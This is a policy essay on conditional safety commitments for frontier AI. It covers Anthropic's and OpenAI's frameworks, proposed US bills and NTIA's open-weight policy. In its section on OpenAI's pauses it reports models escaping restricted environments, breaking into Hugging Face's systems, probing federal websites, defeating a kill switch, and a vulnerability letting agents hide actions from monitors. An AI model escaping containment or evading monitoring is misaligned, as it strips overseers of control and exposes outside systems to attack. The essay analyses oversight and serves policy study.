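Fisheries have had more success with harvest control rules, which turn an estimate of the fish stock into a catch limit by a formula agreed beforehand. Norway and Russia have used one for Barents Sea cod since 2004. In its original form, the rule set a fixed target rate of fishing as long as the spawning stock was above 460,000 tonnes, and limited changes in the quota to 10 percent a year. Below that level, the rate fell in proportion to the stock, so at 230,000 tonnes it would be half the normal rate.

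Kjesbu and colleagues (2014), in *Synergies between climate and management for Atlantic cod fisheries at high latitudes*, examined why the stock then grew to a record size. They simulated the stock under the old way of setting quotas and found that lower fishing pressure, which the rule had made easier to achieve, had roughly doubled the total weight of the cod. Warmer water also helped by enlarging the area where the fish could feed, so the rule explains only part of the growth.

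Accepting cuts when the stock shrinks is the harder test for governments, and Norway and Russia have mostly passed it. They lowered the quota from 885,600 tonnes for 2021 to 340,000 for 2025, though the 2025 quota was about 9 percent above what scientists had advised.

Several features make such a rule easier to keep than the Medicare triggers. Scientists estimate the fish stock every year, and they can simulate a rule before anyone adopts it. The fishing fleets that bear the cuts also benefit when the stock recovers. The most useful feature for AI is that the response grows with the problem, so no single decision is worth an all-out fight. A government could require identity checks when a model breaches 30 of the 100 networks, limit access to vetted customers at 50 and block release at 70. It would still need a firm limit for open weights, because they can't be partly released and then withdrawn.

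### The American proposals of 2026

Five American proposals made between June and December 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Response | Status and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June) | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Fines, a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use | Proposal; outside evaluation within six months of enactment |
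| Amodei's plan (November) | A new frontier model is ready to help build the next | Nobody for the wait; the government for a block | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and power to block training or release | Outline for a law; Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A model that the regulator considers dangerous | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Power to block the model | Proposed, not law |
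| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Introduced on 3 December, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A model that fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary | Power to block release, emergency orders, and limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft; emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

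Anthropic's proposal ends a deferral. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Amodei, explains that in 2023 and 2024 it thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers. It backed transparency laws instead, expecting them to produce the evidence for targeted rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had clearly arrived, mainly because the company's Mythos Preview model had proved so good at finding software vulnerabilities. He also worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. The essay mentions no threshold set in advance for moving from transparency to binding rules.

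The framework has a fairly precise trigger, which covers four violations (Anthropic, 2026). The first three are failing to complete or publish the required reports, hiring an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and giving the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer's own risk assessment or by the evaluator, that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. The first three are good triggers because they are much easier to establish than a model's danger.

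Anthropic offers several optional safeguards against overreach. One would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. This protects developers from political favouritism, but if an evaluator wrongly found a model safe, officials who knew better could not act. Companies might look for lenient evaluators, so the framework proposes rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Another safeguard would require the agency to sue, although temporary measures could apply first if a catastrophe were imminent. With both safeguards, the response would be closer to a power to request action than to a restriction that takes effect by default.

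The framework also suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it as models advance, which is another monitor-and-revisit policy without a trigger. Critics can also question Anthropic's motives. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court when it published the plan. But the rules would cover Anthropic itself, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

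By November the company wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It rejects a general pause. The speed limit is the most automatic response in any of the proposals, since a developer would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, whatever the tests showed. This avoids arguments over ambiguous evidence, but if the wait ran out with no further action, development would resume by default. In the earlier example, officials needed 2 months to evaluate the evidence and 3 to decide, so a 60-day or 90-day wait would cover the evaluation but not the decision.

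Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's own wait is even shorter, at 14 days, and that the company will also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits alone risks losing ground to its rivals, which is a fair reason for the gap between 14 days and 60. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. That objection is less persuasive against a wait than against costly paperwork, because a wait slows the leading companies most.

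The three congressional proposals differ mainly in what happens by default. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, MONITOR, as a full licensing regime. A model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so a slow or underfunded regulator would delay releases. Under FRONTIER, the least prescriptive of the three, the regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. If the regulator did nothing, the model would presumably go on sale.

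FRONTIER has changed a good deal since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the July version, says that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the longer draft behind the bill the best federal framework yet, but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws made it harmful overall. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, though Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of Trahan's revised bill.

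MONITOR and FRONTIER both depend on independent organisations to verify that models are safe. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing" perfect rules won't work and that competing verifiers will adapt better. But verifiers that compete for developers' business may also compete by being lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a similar plan from OpenAI, says that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. It also warns that a required assessment is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. The US centre, with $10 million a year, would struggle to keep up.

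SAFE AI, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have the government run the testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers used them internally as well as before release, which would close a gap in the current US arrangements. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The government's testing centre could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But a future official could decide not to use these powers. To make this a conditional commitment, Congress would have to name a test result at which the centre must set a limit.

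Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the 18-month delay. If the act became law on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029. At the recent pace of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models would gain about 25 points in that time, which is most of the gap between OpenAI's o3 and the best Claude model on sale in late 2026.

Emergency orders would be available almost from the start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first 18 months, the response would therefore depend largely on whether the Commerce Secretary thought a danger was serious and immediate enough. Congress could at least require the evaluations sooner. Anthropic's framework allows six months for outside evaluation,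 and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

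## How company if-then commitments have fared since 2023

Companies have worked under their own conditional commitments since 2023, and several of their models have reached or come close to the thresholds. Anthropic has the longest record. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since published frontier safety frameworks. These policies link the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models to the safeguards those capabilities require.

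### Anthropic's levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It covered both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic specified these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what safeguards such capable models would need. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

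The first year's problems were fairly minor, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to report them. In October 2024, Anthropic said it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the 2023 policy's "6x scaling buffer", which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic said its methods couldn't yet support confident predictions of that kind, so it relied on rough ones. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

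Version 2.0 of the policy, from the same month, widened an escape clause that would almost never have applied. The 2023 version had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

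Anthropic's policy had its first real test in May 2025. On 14 May, the company amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It called the amendment minor, and the change may have been realistic about what the company could achieve. But the timing gives outsiders good reason to wonder whether the release date influenced the judgement about insiders.

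Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the new model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers, and tighter control over who could access the weights. Anthropic had published a plan for most of these safeguards seven months earlier. At this level, the commitment did what its designers wanted, which was to make the company prepare expensive safeguards before it needed them.

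### What version 3.0 changed

The next threshold that Anthropic's models approached was for AI research. The policy called this threshold AI R&D-4 and defined it as the ability to do all the work of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

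On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do regardless of its conclusion.

Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the threshold at about the time a model might have crossed it. The new threshold is much higher. A model must be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the next level up. Anthropic doesn't have to make an affirmative case when a model crosses the new threshold. The sabotage report covered some of the same ground, so the practical loss was smaller than it looks.

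The bigger change was to the pause commitment. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier policy's description of itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep some of the old commitments whatever its competitors do, including at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now only recommends the others to the whole industry, including RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights.

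Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't regard as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company went ahead with them. It covers models the company uses only internally if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones. This is an improvement because internal models are the largest gap in the government monitoring described earlier.

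The rewrite also dropped references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a full category in the policy, but Anthropic had listed them as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund guess that the company had come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, that judgement looked mistaken once Anthropic saw how well its own Mythos Preview model could hack.

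Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the AI research threshold and said explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.
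- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between reports.

None of these restored the pause commitment. The freedom to pause in version 3.1 adds no commitment, since a company can always stop its own work. In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, which is a firmer promise but a much smaller one.

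### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to its thresholds having turned out to be ambiguous, and its biology results support this. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the response had to change, because in May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 despite an unclear result, at what it describes as a reasonable cost.

By 2026 caution had become harder, because the safeguards that Anthropic had in mind for higher levels were far more demanding. RAND says that the strictest of its own security standards is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had treated every unclear result at those levels as a crossing, it might have had to stop altogether. The difficulty was the combination of unclear results and safeguards that the company couldn't put in place. The new research threshold isn't obviously clearer.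 Readers couldn't tell whether it referred to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers, so version 3.1 had to clarify it.

Anthropic argues that if it alone slowed down, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real collective action problem, but the 2024 escape clause already dealt with it. Under that clause, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them only by pointing to a careless rival. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will strengthen them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

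The change of starting point matters because it removes the penalty for using the clause. Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards and appeal to the US government. Now it can use the weaker safeguards without announcing them. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, which is hard to test and which any rival could believe about itself.

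Anthropic's complaint about slow government action was fair in February 2026, but the company never tried pausing, the strongest form of persuasion available to it. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They also argue that a company that blames its retreat on missing regulation should lobby harder for regulation. Anthropic partly answered this in June, when it proposed binding rules for itself and its competitors.

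The most interesting reason is that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold met if doing so leads to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 may have been honest, but an outsider can't be sure, because the company that made the ruling would have had to do the extra work if it had ruled the other way.

Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic's pause commitment. Anthropic could have obeyed it and fallen behind its rivals. It could have kept the commitment but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, say why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise nobody will keep.

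Williams and Freund don't consider keeping the commitment and letting an outside party decide whether the threshold has been reached, which would have directly addressed Anthropic's incentive to deny it. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund argue separately that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the public version is heavily redacted. Now that the pause commitment is gone, Anthropic has less reason to deny that a threshold has been met, but declaring it also achieves less.

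### Gradual escalation and the broken promise

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of version 3.0, liked its emphasis on public risk reporting. But he told TIME he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could increase gradually without binary thresholds to trigger an alarm at any one point.

Suppose Anthropic published a Risk Report every four months, and each found the risk 20 percent higher than the last. Each increase would look tolerable beside the previous report. After two years the risk would have roughly tripled, without any report recording a change large enough to make anyone stop. The fourth of the six increases would have crossed a fixed threshold set at twice the starting level. A careful reader could still notice the trend, and the overall risk estimate should help, but nobody would be obliged to act on it.

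Other critics say that Anthropic broke its word. Their best evidence is that Anthropic itself referred to a public commitment not to train or deploy. The escape clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that many people understood the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has called the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause that version's biggest change.

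Anthropic's defence is that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, and so withdrew the promise before it fell due, while keeping the safeguards already in place. This is true, and it makes the episode different from quietly ignoring a rule. The episode is very similar to the repeal of Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board, which Congress abolished before it could be triggered. A promise gives little protection if whoever made it can withdraw it as the threshold approaches, because that is when people wanted the protection.

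Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, and they worry less than others about the loss of the pause commitment because they had never thought Anthropic likely to carry it out. They still think that dropping it makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Whether the new policy is better will depend on how Anthropic carries it out. By April 2026 the company had met two fairly easy Roadmap goals, launching ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention.

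### Thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind declared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

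Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and sets early-warning tests below them, so that a model should set off an alert before it becomes dangerous. This resembles the two-threshold trigger described earlier. In August 2025 the company said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company couldn't yet say whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with extra safeguards as a precaution.

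| Company and date | Threshold | What the company concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3, chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Classifiers on questions and answers, tighter security for weights |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | High, biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution | Refusal training, monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts |
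| Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Early warning, weapons of mass destruction | Alert reached, critical level uncertain | Extra safeguards at release |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Treated a model as High for the first time | Safeguards against misuse, strengthened at each later launch |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Threshold met | Isolated test environments, wider monitoring, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |

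In the first four rows, the companies acted without proof that a model was dangerous. In effect, they put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, although no law required this. This was practical because they could add the filters and security measures to a product and then sell it. The fifth case was more demanding because the framework required safeguards during development, when the company had nothing to sell yet.

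That case began on the night of 6 August 2026. After several days of internal tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Under the framework, a model qualifies as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

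OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extending monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. This is a clear example of a written trigger leading to a response, which came within a day, compared with 17 months for the government in the earlier example.

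OpenAI then gathered better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the questions might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on that version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer the browser was running on. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the Critical threshold met.

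The same document declared the safeguards sufficient for release, and OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 28 days after it had first been unable to rule out the Critical level. The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient was fairly good but partial. In tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers of protection would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

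OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, and decided both that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. It said it would involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing, but none of them has a vote under the framework.

### What caused OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with capability thresholds. In July, during a test, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments.

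OpenAI had no monitor running on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that monitors only the models it already considers dangerous will miss the ones it has underestimated. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff responsible for such judgements, that month, but OpenAI denies this (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

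OpenAI soon wrote a better trigger. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

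This rule has nearly everything a conditional commitment needs. The indicator is the investigators' finding, named teams decide, the response is a pause, and there is a deadline. The rule also puts the burden of proof on continuing, since the activity must stop if the result is still unclear after 30 minutes. The monitoring takes substantial compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute of the work being monitored. But the rule applies to one activity at a time and sets no condition for stopping frontier training as a whole.

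On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

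OpenAI's own incident report ties the pause to the escape, but the cause looked different at first, when the public learned of the pause on about 25 September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

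Nothing in these accounts connects the pause to a written threshold for stopping frontier training. OpenAI had declared Astra over the Critical threshold three weeks earlier, so that threshold can't have been a new trigger. The pause could reasonably be said to fit the framework's purpose, because the framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model and the escape was evidence that OpenAI's were inadequate. But the model that escaped was a research model, and OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the incident. Most likely, its leaders were alarmed and used their general power to stop.

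The condition for resuming was just as loose. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", without naming a test or a date. It then barred internet access, tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the pause was announced, and OpenAI gave its account of the resumption on 23 October.

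The exercise was sensible, and it uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. But an outsider couldn't have determined whether OpenAI had met its condition, either on 30 September or on 1 October. During the pause, the company also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

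OpenAI's conduct was in some ways better than its written commitments. It stopped when something alarming happened, although no published rule clearly required a general pause. But such decisions depend on who is in charge and how much a pause would hurt the company at the time. The July and September pauses were short, so they provide little evidence about whether the company would accept a six-month pause while a rival released its next model.

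### Scores for the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, and reduces them, and who is responsible.

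The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. Companies could have improved a great deal by borrowing from one another, but even a framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to search systematically for risks that nobody had thought of, and to specify a capability threshold at which they would pause development. Anthropic's pause commitment was still in force, but it depended on whether safeguards were ready for the next capability level. Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, so the policy didn't make clear which future capability would trigger a pause.

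The study measures what companies wrote, which is only a rough guide to what they will do. OpenAI paused in September 2026 despite having a vague framework, and a company with a clear one could rewrite it just before it applied. The study's criteria also come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accident data. AI lacks comparable data, so a numerical limit on risk is harder to justify. Still, if a company hasn't written down a stopping point, no one can later show that the company passed it. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which further weakened the commitment to halt.

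### Companies and governments, part by part

On most of the six parts of a conditional commitment, companies start with large advantages over a government that has deferred a restriction.

| Part | Company frameworks | Government deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests of the company's own models, including unreleased ones | Often unspecified, or limited to models that developers choose to share |
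| Threshold | Usually written down, though often vague | Often absent; the US template for open-weight models declined to suggest any |
| Monitor | In-house testers with full access | A small office, usually with voluntary access |
| Decision-maker | The company's leadership | Often several agencies, with none clearly responsible |
| Response | Can begin within a day | May need months of drafting or a new law |
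| Date | Tied to the next release or training run | None, unless the promise includes one |

A company can examine its own model without outside permission and stop its own training without a new law, which probably explains why several company thresholds led to real safeguards. The same control also makes it easy for a company to change its commitments. Anthropic replaced its research threshold two weeks after reporting that crossing it was getting hard to rule out. OpenAI announced a revision of its framework eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, although it described the revision as an extension.

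Outsiders can complain about a breach, but they usually have no power to rule on it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its first model at the High level for hacking without the safeguards its framework required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because OpenAI was interpreting its own rule, its reading prevailed in practice.

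Outside scrutiny has increased since then. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers told Reuters they hadn't verified the fixes. In November, the company began letting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

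These assessors can do part of the monitor's job, and they make it harder for a company to mislead the public about what its models can do, but they can't order a pause. Legal duties cover only some of the companies' commitments, because both companies keep a separate document for those duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law, and the company is free to change those.

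## The US decision to monitor open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden instructed the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110 on AI, to study open-weight models and recommend a policy on them. The department gave the job to NTIA, its telecommunications agency, which held two public events and received 332 written comments. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), on 30 July 2024. "Dual-use foundation model" was the order's term for a large general-purpose model that people could misuse to cause serious harm.

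### The choice to wait

In the *Policy Approaches* chapter of its report, NTIA weighed three options. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor the models while building up the means to respond, or leave open models alone and perhaps promote them. A restriction might make it harder for amateurs to obtain biological weapons and for rival states to build on published models. But it would hamper research, including safety research, and could drive investment and talent abroad. The danger would also remain if other countries kept publishing weights.

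NTIA chose monitoring because it judged the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. Its *FACT SHEET* (2024) limits the advice against restriction to "currently available systems". The main argument for waiting was that a ban would stop outsiders from studying the models and so deprive the government of much of the evidence it needed. Gans makes a similar case for learning through use. Both arguments are weaker for catastrophic risks, as NTIA recognised when it warned that, without better research and monitoring, the evidence for a restriction might emerge only after somebody had built or released the dangerous model.

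NTIA's *Recommendations* calls for the government to collect evidence about capabilities, risks and benefits, evaluate it by comparing indicators with specified thresholds, and act on the result where appropriate. NTIA conceded that the government still lacked the means to monitor and address many of these risks, so much of its advice was a request for staff and expertise. In the earlier worked comparison, deferring beat restricting only if the government had a fair chance of detecting the danger and responding in time. NTIA's July 2024 recommendation to defer therefore relied on the government gaining the missing capacity before it was needed.

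### The six parts in July 2024

NTIA did its best work on the indicators. It wanted the government to keep a portfolio of risk cases, including unlikely ones, and to give each at least one leading indicator, which is a sign of what open-weight models will later be able to do. One indicator was the policymaking runway, which NTIA suggested tracking by comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time. NTIA also listed ten factors that might show that a model needs attention, from training compute to the number of people who use it. Size alone was already an unreliable guide. Biden's order referred to models with tens of billions of parameters, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several tests.

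NTIA set no thresholds, but it did offer two versions of a general standard. In one passage, the government may restrict weights if the risks "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits. In another, it should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially" outweigh the marginal benefit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* calls the second version "a relatively high standard". That seems right, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. It also doesn't help an official compare, say, a small chance of an epidemic with cheaper software for thousands of firms.

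The baseline makes the standard even harder to apply. NTIA measured marginal risk against existing technologies, including closed models. Closed models are usually more capable, so an open-weight model that can break into a company's network may seem to add little risk because some closed model can do the same. The assessed marginal risk depends on whether the evaluator compares the open model with the closed one as customers get it, with safeguards and monitoring, or as a laboratory runs it, with the safeguards off.

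For monitoring, NTIA pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models before and after release, and to research at other agencies such as the Department of Energy. NTIA put nobody in charge of the whole portfolio. In its template, it recommended deferring to agencies that already tracked AI risks in their own fields.

NTIA did not say who would decide. It addressed its advice to "the federal government" and, in the template, to an unnamed agency for each risk, so a model that raised both a biological and a hacking risk could have ended up with no agency responsible for it.

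The government could respond by banning the distribution of a model entirely, allowing access only through the developer's servers, requiring a licence before release, or making hosting platforms remove restricted weights. It could also leave the weights alone and instead restrict laboratory materials or improve email filters. NTIA named export law and new legislation as possible legal bases but did not examine them in detail. It expected challenges on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment, and thought that restrictions based on a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control would face fewer of them. The government had a duty only to "consider" intervening, the loosest of the four degrees of commitment described earlier.

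NTIA gave no date for setting the thresholds or revisiting the question, so nobody could show that the government had failed to follow through. The report was also not strictly a government commitment, because it was one agency's advice to a president with less than six months left in office.

### What the next administration kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This didn't withdraw NTIA's report, but it removed several things that NTIA had been counting on. One was the order's provision for collecting information, including safety test results, from developers of certain dual-use models. NTIA had cited this provision as a significant step towards better evidence. The revocation also removed a federal hiring drive for AI specialists and the official definition of a dual-use foundation model, which had defined the class of models that NTIA wanted the government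 to monitor.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called on developers to make open-source and open-weight models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025). Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the plan gave a section to encouraging such models. This partly continued the approach of NTIA, which had also wanted the government to support openness, for instance with subsidies, while it monitored the risks. The plan also told the Commerce Department to study Chinese models, though the research Reuters describes concerned censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points rather than weapons or hacking.

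By late 2026 the public record on the six parts was uneven:

| Part | What NTIA left for others to do | Public evidence of later work |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Keep a list of risks, each with its own indicators | Repeated tests of Chinese open-weight models; no maintained list found |
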